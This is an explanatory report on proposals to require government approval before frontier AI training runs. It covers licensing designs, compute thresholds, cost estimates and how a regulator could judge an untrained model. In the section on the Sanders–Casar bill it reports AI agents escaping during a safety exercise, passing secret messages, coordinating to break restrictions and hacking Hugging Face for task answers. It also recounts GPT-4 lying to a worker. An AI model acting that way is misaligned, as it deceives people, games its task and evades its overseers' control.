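# Government approval of frontier AI training runs, and the range between private labs and state-run AI development

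## What is government approval of a training run, and what lies between private and state-run AI?

Government approval of a training run is a legal requirement that a company get a public authority's consent before starting the computation that produces a large AI model. Proposals for such a rule cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced in existence. The company stays in private hands and pays for its own work, but the state can veto what it builds. Training approval falls between leaving private firms free to build what they like and nationalisation, in which the state takes over the firms or their key assets. The United States has no such rule. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, rejected licensing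 and set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for showing models to the government before release.

A delay at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives an idea of what government approval would change. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was ready to extend it.

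Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to begin the delay, nor does it need any to end it. Under training approval, the company would have to file an application describing the planned run, its security and the tests it meant to do, and it could not begin the run until the authority approved it. If the authority thought the protection against theft was too weak, it could refuse or attach a condition. A competitor with the same weakness would get the same answer, whether or not its management wanted to wait.

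### What a run produces and what it costs

A new model starts as a huge array of random numbers. Computers train it by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring how far its output is from what it should be, and adjusting the numbers slightly. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that can be copied, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Much of the reason for putting a check at the start of a run is that there is no new model to steal or misuse yet.

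The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, each counted as one FLOP. GPT-1 took OpenAI 18 quintillion FLOP to train in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) in 2026, about fifty million times as many, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to an interview with its president, Greg Brockman, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

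Companies rarely publish the price of a run, so the figures are estimates. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the costliest run to date with data that reach July 2026, and arrives at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. In an earlier study Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Astra, which came out after Poleg's data end, may already have done so. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money by working out how many chip-hours a run takes and multiplying by the hourly rent:

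cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate assumes a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second that achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak in pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those rates, 10²⁷ operations would cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. OpenAI used newer chips, which do each operation more cheaply, so the lower end is more accurate and may still be too high.

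The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on computing. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They found that the share for final runs was 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. An approval rule that applied only to the final run would not cover most of that research.

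Few companies can afford to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five developers at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The smallest, SpaceXAI, had access to about 600,000 chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents), and the largest, OpenAI, had access to about 1.7 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which also puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

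OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. American companies control about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in the New York Times. An American licensing authority would therefore deal with only a few applicants and a few cloud companies, nearly all of them subject to American law.

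### Where a government could step in

A model passes through five stages: planning, training, testing, internal deployment and release. At the planning stage, the lab secures chips and electricity, tries out ideas in small experiments and decides how large the run will be. A government can ask the lab to report its plan, require the lab to get the plan approved, or regulate the data center where the run will take place.

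Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives an example in which each stage needs its own licence. Microsoft would need one for its data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. Smith also describes two simpler designs. A lab could get one licence before development begins and keep it by meeting conditions throughout. Or it could need a licence only to deploy, and the regulator would then review how safely and securely it had trained the model. Under this deployment-only design, any lab could start training without a licence, but it might spend a billion dollars on a model it isn't allowed to sell.

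Training takes weeks or months and produces partly trained versions of the model along the way. A regulator can require tests on these versions at intervals and order a halt if the results are bad. Thieves can also steal them. Smith argues against checking only at deployment because a rival state could steal a frontier model trained on a badly secured computing cluster before any release rule applied.

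Testing comes after training, though in practice it starts before training ends. The company, and sometimes outside specialists, test whether the model can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards hold. In June 2026 Amodei proposed making outside testing compulsory. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), independent examiners would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation before its public launch. They would look at cybersecurity, biological weapons, the automation of dangerous research and the potential to escape human control. The proposals concerned only deployment, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that they went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

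Companies deploy models internally before release, and sometimes instead of it, using them for their own tasks, including research on the next model. A rule about public launches does not cover this internal use. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out this gap, warning that staff could misuse an unreleased model or that it could leak to adversaries. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company.

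By November Amodei had moved in the same direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block the training or the use. It also called for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a markedly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

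The stage at which a delay applies affects how much it slows AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put both of Anthropic's voluntary measures through a forecasting model. The six-week postponement of pretraining delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if the company applied it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These numbers depend on a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but the reason for the difference is easier to accept. Research continues while one run waits, whereas a limit on using new models for research slows everything that comes after. An authority that approved training runs mainly to slow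 AI down would have to take this difference into account, but one concerned with theft would not, since even a short delay gives time to improve security.

Release is the last stage. A company can withdraw a model it offers as an online service, because it keeps the weights, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The US government intervened at this stage in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of that month. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of volatile policy.

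### Notification, testing, approval and prohibition

People often call all of these measures "regulation" or "licensing", but they differ a good deal in what the company may do while it waits.

Under a duty of notification, a developer must tell the authority what it plans or what it has built, but may proceed without waiting for approval. The authority learns that the run exists and can respond only with whatever other powers it has.

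Under mandatory testing, a company may not take the next step, usually release, until the testers have finished. It can keep training and work on other things in the meantime. Testers need at least a partly trained model, so a testing rule cannot delay the start of a run. A bad result also does not stop anything unless someone has the power to act on it.

Under an approval requirement, a company may prepare for a training run but may not start it until the authority consents. If the authority does nothing, the run does not happen. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and an understaffed office could easily cause a delay that long without finding anything wrong. A legislature can soften the requirement by treating silence after a fixed number of days as consent, but the public then bears the risk if the regulator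 is too slow to finish its review.

Under a prohibition, a company cannot apply for permission. A prohibition can be permanent or short. Amodei's waiting period is a short prohibition because it would apply for 60 to 90 days to every model that advanced the frontier, however safe the model looked.

His proposal that the government should be able to block training resembles approval, but a lab could begin a run without asking, and the government would have to find an unacceptable risk to stop it. Under an approval rule, the lab has to make its case before it starts. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is. Lifland supports the power to block but expects contested judgement calls, given the present state of risk assessment. Practice can also differ from the law. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early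 access to their models and consultation before big launches, although the executive order made both voluntary. If firms start waiting for approval that no statute requires, they will be subject to de facto licensing.

### Who owns the lab and who decides

Approval is one of several ways to divide power between a state and its AI labs. The main arrangements differ in who owns the lab, who pays, who can start a training run, who can stop one, and how many projects there are.

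| Arrangement | Who owns the lab? | Who pays? | Who can start a run? | Who can stop one? | How many projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated firms | Private shareholders | Investors and customers | The firm | The firm | As many as can raise the money |
| Firms with disclosure duties | Private shareholders | Investors and customers | The firm, once it has told the state | The firm | As many as can raise the money |
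| Licensed firms | Private shareholders | Investors and customers | The firm, with state consent | The firm or the state | As many as get a licence |
| Supervised competition | Private shareholders | Investors and customers, with some state contracts | The firm, with state consent and under security rules | The firm or the state | Several |
| State project run by contractors | Private shareholders; the state owns the resulting model | The state | The state | The state | One |
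| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state, or managers it appoints | The state | Usually one |

The table's entries are simplified. A cloud company that rents out the chips can in practice also stop a run by ending the contract, and the Cairo Review expects such companies to become something like regulators. Who pays is also less settled than the table suggests. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to the reading of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The largest labs plan infrastructure that costs more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise on their own, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A government that took over a lab would take on bills of this size. A lab that ran short of money might also ask the state for help,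 and accept conditions it would have opposed if they had been proposed as regulation.

Private shareholders own the lab in five of the table's six rows, but the power to start a training run shifts from the firm to the state down those rows. A licensed firm can be entirely privately owned and still need government consent to train a model, to use it internally and to release it. A contractor stays privately owned and keeps its staff, but builds what the government orders. Governments can also move down the table gradually without buying any shares, a process known as soft nationalisation.

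A government can also own a lab without controlling it. As owner, it has the right to appoint the managers, but it may then leave them alone. Private companies already separate ownership from control, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. One special share gives a company formed by the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on the profits. A trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Another class of shares, held mostly by business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary stock but almost no votes. A government that bought shares of this last class would own part of Anthropic with almost no say in its decisions, whereas a share like the founders' would give it a great deal of say but no claim on the profits.

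So a state's stake in a technology company reveals little until the terms are known. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and the Cairo Review reports that Trump has also shown interest in government stakes in the leading AI labs. Yet in June 2026 his administration held back Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese authorities steer private labs through model registration, the allocation of computing power, state purchasing and party channels. They could take over the labs more easily than the US government could, but they have less need to and would risk losing the engineers.

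## Who has proposed that labs need permission before they train?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known early call for licensing. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Altman's opening statement mentioned both the development and the release of models, so his proposal included approval for training. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control.

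Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easier to define, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. An ability threshold is better suited to approving a model's release than its training, because a company chooses the amount of computation before a run but discovers most of the model's abilities during or after it.

Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a more cautious paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and some means of making companies comply. One such means was a licence, which developers would need to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially to develop one. They argued that a licence can prevent harm, whereas fines come after it. But they thought that licensing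 the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and reserved licensing for models that could seriously threaten public safety.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed licensing companies in a one-page framework in September 2023. It covered developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report incidents. The framework did not require separate approval for each training run, so a licensed company could have started its next model without asking again. In 2025, the two senators introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced systems before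 deployment.

### OpenAI's change of position

Altman took nearly the opposite position two years later. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm America in the AI race. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was leading and its premise shaky, because the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of large general-purpose models without requiring prior approval. Still, Altman asked for a single, light federal framework and did not defend the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. OpenAI had already urged the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws and rely on voluntary cooperation with the companies.

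Commercial interest could explain both of Altman's positions. A licence is easier for a market leader to obtain than for a newcomer, which has fewer lawyers and testers. By 2025 Chinese developers had come much closer to the frontier, and an American licence would have delayed OpenAI but not them. Altman may also have changed his mind about how well governments regulate. His testimony is therefore weak evidence about whether licensing would work.

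OpenAI's tone has since changed again. In September 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, an Associated Press report in Fortune, listed Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among the industry leaders at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for greater government oversight. But calling for oversight can mean asking for much less than a licence requirement.

### The Center for AI Policy's tiers

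Advocacy groups wrote the more detailed designs. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, founded in Washington in 2023, soon found out how hard it is to decide whom to cover. It first defined frontier AI by several alternative criteria. These included training on more than a trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads, and scoring 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

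Researchers who read the draft pointed out that it covered Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, already hosted more than 3,000 models with Llama 2 in their names, and each might have needed a government review. An exam score of 70 per cent was roughly what the model behind the original ChatGPT achieved, and the critics thought that model was very far from catastrophic.

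The group replied that its definition covered the models an agency would have legal authority over, and that the agency would restrict far fewer. It had made the definition broad because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training. This did not satisfy the critics, who expected an agency with thousands of applications either to examine each one and anger everyone it delayed for no reason, or to approve them all without review.

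The Center conceded part of this. It dropped the token criterion, promised to exempt existing open models and adopted a tiered system. Developers of less worrying systems would only have to report to the agency, while those in the top tier would need a licence. A model that technically met the definition but was clearly harmless could get a fast-track exemption. In April 2024 the Center put the idea into a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, with four levels of concern.

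Tiers and exemptions do much to reduce the problem of volume, because they let an agency spend its time on a few large projects. But someone then has to decide quickly, and often from the developer's own description, whether a model is harmless. If an official wrongly exempts a dangerous model, the agency can no longer veto it.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, would base its main licences on computing power rather than exam scores. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. (The Trump administration has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI; it tests models but cannot license them.) The president would nominate a panel of commissioners from both parties, and the Senate would confirm them.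 Fees from the regulated companies could fund the regulator, as drug makers' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

The training licence is training approval in the full sense, and it applies to any developer that plans a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant must submit a detailed plan to manage the risks of building and deploying the model, including a way to shut it down if the risk becomes unacceptable. The threshold is about a hundredth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A run of that size would cost very roughly $12 million to $56 million, also about a hundredth of the cost of Astra's, so many more companies can afford one than can afford a frontier run.

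The compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This is meant to stop unlicensed developers from renting the machines they need.

This second threshold is surprisingly low. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so roughly a hundred of them reach the limit. Running at full speed without a break, those hundred chips would take more than three years to perform the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence:

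10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

A low limit makes it harder for a developer to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. But it would also cover universities and medium-sized firms that have no prospect of training a frontier model. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers, has access to about 6,000 times as much computing power as the limit.

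ControlAI's third licence, the application licence, is for developers who build products on a model that already has a licence. They would declare the product's purpose and the sector it is for, such as medicine or finance. An application that closely resembled an approved one and added no significant capability would get automatic approval, though it might still need consent from its sector's regulator. The licence is meant to stop developers from modifying a licensed model until it is much more capable than the one the regulator examined. It is also meant to stop companies from building a general-purpose system, seeking approval for one narrow use and then selling it for everything else.

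Some prohibitions would apply whatever licence a company holds, even to models below the computing thresholds. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve or develop other AI systems, or escape its designated environment. The regulator could forbid access to outside networks, even if the developer had authorised it. Developers would also need a safety case, a structured argument for why a model will not use its dangerous abilities.

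These bans would probably affect frontier labs more than the licences would. Labs already use their models to help build the next ones, and many AI agents are useful because they can work on outside systems. If a regulator applied the ban on AI improving AI literally, it could not license frontier labs as they now operate.

ControlAI has published a second version under the same title for use in any country. It keeps the three licences and is more explicit about enforcement. A regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law.

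### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed similar ideas in Congress. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a permission system that would take effect after the pause. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

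Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The proposed pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

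The pause therefore has no end date. Its length would depend on how fast the president and Senate filled the department's posts, how easily the department could hire experts the labs also want, and how long it took to write the rules. A dispute over appointments could hold up every large American training run, including those nobody thought dangerous.

Once the pause ended, Stan reports, no company could develop or sell advanced AI without a government charter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The charter is a company licence, like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, and the final approval is a release licence. How close the bill comes to training approval depends on whether the department would have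 to accept a plan before work began. If it did, it could veto each run. If companies only had to notify the department by filing the plan, the department would have to threaten the company's charter instead.

Officials would also follow the work between those two steps. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, would have the agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life. This would require access to models inside the companies long before the public saw them. The agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

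A person who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face being dissolved by law, informally called the "corporate death penalty".

### Would the bill leave anything to permit?

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The definition in the early summary included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That would have left very few frontier systems that could be permitted. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually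 understood as AI that equals people at most kinds of mental work. If he was right, the bill as first summarized would have banned the model.

Press reports on the introduced bill describe the banned system as one that "beats" or "exceeds" human performance. Under this wording, a general-purpose model could still be eligible for approval if it equaled people in most fields, or surpassed them in some and fell short in most. By this definition alone, a wide range of systems above the 10²⁵ threshold would fall outside the ban.

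A second prohibition removes most of that band. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that showed any one of them. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, to modify its own functions and to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions.

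Sanders and Casar themselves have said that current models can hack into computers in this way and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier labs' existing models, which is correct if the bill is read literally. The trait of deceiving people might cover even older models. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a picture puzzle for it.

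Two kinds of large system could still get approval. One is a specialised model, such as one for medicine or weather, that never acquires the listed traits. Casar seems to have these in mind when he stresses that the bill would not pause all AI and could leave room for medical breakthroughs. The other is a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities the developer has removed under the agency's supervision. How many models could qualify that way depends on whether developers can remove an ability thoroughly and how strictly the department reads words like "greatly accelerate". As written, the bill would stop frontier development of general-purpose AI but permit some large projects behind the frontier.

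The criminal penalties could add an informal approval step before training. Schlangen points out that they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial risk. Developers cannot be sure before a large run that the model will lack all six traits, so a cautious company would want the department's written agreement before starting, even if the rules only required it to file a plan.

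### The sponsors' reasons and the critics' reply

The sponsors' main reason is that the companies are losing control of what they build. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In its longest example, over 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios, the agents had escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assigned task.

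That incident is good evidence for stronger containment and for outside monitoring of models inside companies. It is less direct evidence for requiring permission before training, because the agents ran on existing models and escaped during a test. The pause would help mainly by preventing more capable models from doing the same thing with worse results. Sanders fears an event on the scale of the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic, and the press release warns that AI that has already helped create new viruses could help make biological weapons.

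The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI have each promised to stop development if a system becomes too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In September Sanders and Casar could find no meaningful step by any company to honour these pledges. Anthropic later postponed a training run, which partly answers the criticism, but it made that decision alone, and Casar objects to leaving such decisions to the companies. He told reporters that voluntary commitments that depend on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

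Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course.

Opponents focus on the benefits people would lose under a pause. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He expects more capable systems to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding to the announcement, before the full text came out, but the change of definition does little to address his objection. Many of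 the benefits he lists would come from general-purpose models far above the 10²⁵ threshold. The pause would stop those models, and the list of traits might then ban them.

Others agree that the danger is real but oppose the bill's remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for them. Trump rejects the premise, describing AI as a race that the United States is winning and must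 keep winning.

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He hopes it will win some Republican votes. His proposal came just after METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks and that AI's own contribution to research caused most of the acceleration. A narrow bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason notes the current bill uses once and never defines.

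### What the proposals share and what they leave open

All these proposals require the developer to satisfy a public body before taking some step. They exempt most AI development and use computing power, ability or risk to define what is covered. They differ more in what needs permission and in how much they leave the regulator to decide.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Which systems | What the regulator would decide |
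|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | Development and release | Those above a capability threshold | The threshold and the safety standards |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | Wide deployment, possibly development | Those that could seriously threaten public safety | The standards, and whether a developer meets them |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | The company | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Which models count, and whether a company's risk controls are adequate |
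| Center for AI Policy, 2023–24 | Work on the highest-risk systems | Several tiers by level of concern | Which models are harmless enough for the fast track |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centres and applications | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP; data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; products built on licensed models | The thresholds, the quality of the safety plan, and shutdowns |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | The company and public deployment; possibly each development plan | Systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations | When the pause ends, what the rules require, and whether a system has a forbidden trait |

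ControlAI would give its regulator the most discretion. An expert board would define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence, so it could raise a threshold that caught too many harmless models or lower one that developers had learned to stay under. The board could also extend the law to many more companies without a vote in Congress. Sanders and Casar write the forbidden traits into their bill, which makes it harder for a future department to weaken them, but also to correct a definition that covers nearly every useful model.

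Neither approach settles how much evidence is enough to approve a run. ControlAI would require a robust argument that a model will not use its dangerous abilities, and Sanders and Casar would require a plan before development. The regulator would have to decide what makes the argument convincing or the plan acceptable for a model the developer has not yet trained.

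## How could a regulator judge a model that does not exist yet?

Before a training run starts, a regulator can inspect the plan, the data centre and the company's earlier models, but it cannot test the new model. Suppose a law requires permission for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a lab applies to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that become its weights, on 50 trillion tokens of text.

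### One application from start to finish

The lab first works out whether it needs permission. Engineers use a standard approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust that parameter. The lab's plan therefore comes to

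6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is three times the threshold. With chips that reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the run would cost roughly $360 million to $1.7 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the H100 class, working at 35 per cent of peak speed, would finish it in about 100 days.

The lab then files documents describing the run, the data and the site, along with a security plan, test results for its latest model, a forecast of what the new one will be able to do, a schedule of tests, and stopping rules. A stopping rule specifies in advance a result at which the lab will pause, such as a partly trained model breaking into a simulated company network without help. Without such a rule, the lab would have to decide whether a result is alarming after spending hundreds of millions of dollars, when it has a strong incentive to continue.

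Reviewers can check the security plan most thoroughly, because the buildings, staff and computers already exist. Smith suggests conditions such as secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can access the model, and programmes to catch disloyal employees. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different machines, so the plan has to cover more than one file.

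The regulator can refuse, ask for more evidence, or approve the run with conditions. A likely condition is a series of tests at fixed points, for example after 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the planned computation. These tests are difficult because a partly trained model has not yet gone through post-training, the later stage in which a lab teaches it to follow instructions and to reason, and it may perform far below its potential. Testers would have to briefly post-train each intermediate version before examining it.

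If a test result triggers a stopping rule, the lab pauses and the regulator decides whether the run may continue under tighter safeguards. Stopping the run does not remove the danger, because the partly trained model still exists. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Stopping 10 per cent of the way through training leaves a much weaker model to guard than stopping at 60 per cent, so the early tests are the most valuable, although they give the weakest evidence.

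### What the previous model reveals

The simplest forecast, that a new model will be somewhat better than the last one, would have failed badly for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

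A score near zero is ambiguous when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.6 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it about 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the task score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes research that found the same pattern in real tests, where a sudden jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another.

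A regulator should therefore ask for scores on the separate steps as well as on the complete task. But partial scores would not have given full warning of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also grades the software crashes its models can cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases and its highest, the third level, only once. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs. The UK government's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos Preview a step up, though on a trend that was already rising fast. A reviewer who followed the trend would have expected hacking ability to improve, but probably not by this much.

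### Forecasts from smaller runs

Labs also train small models and extrapolate. They can predict the loss well, which is a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, confirms that overall loss is predictable before training but that sudden transitions spoil such forecasts for particular abilities. Regulators care about abilities, so a forecaster has to add a second step from the loss to a test score, often with a formula such as

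score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

The forecaster fits a, b and c to the small models and then puts in the loss expected for the large one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often such forecasts work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the models improved. Small changes of method also affected the results. On one test of common sense, one research team's models followed a clean trend, while another team's rose and fell. An applicant could exploit this by trying several methods and submitting the most reassuring forecast. A regulator can prevent that by choosing the tests and the method before the lab trains its small models.

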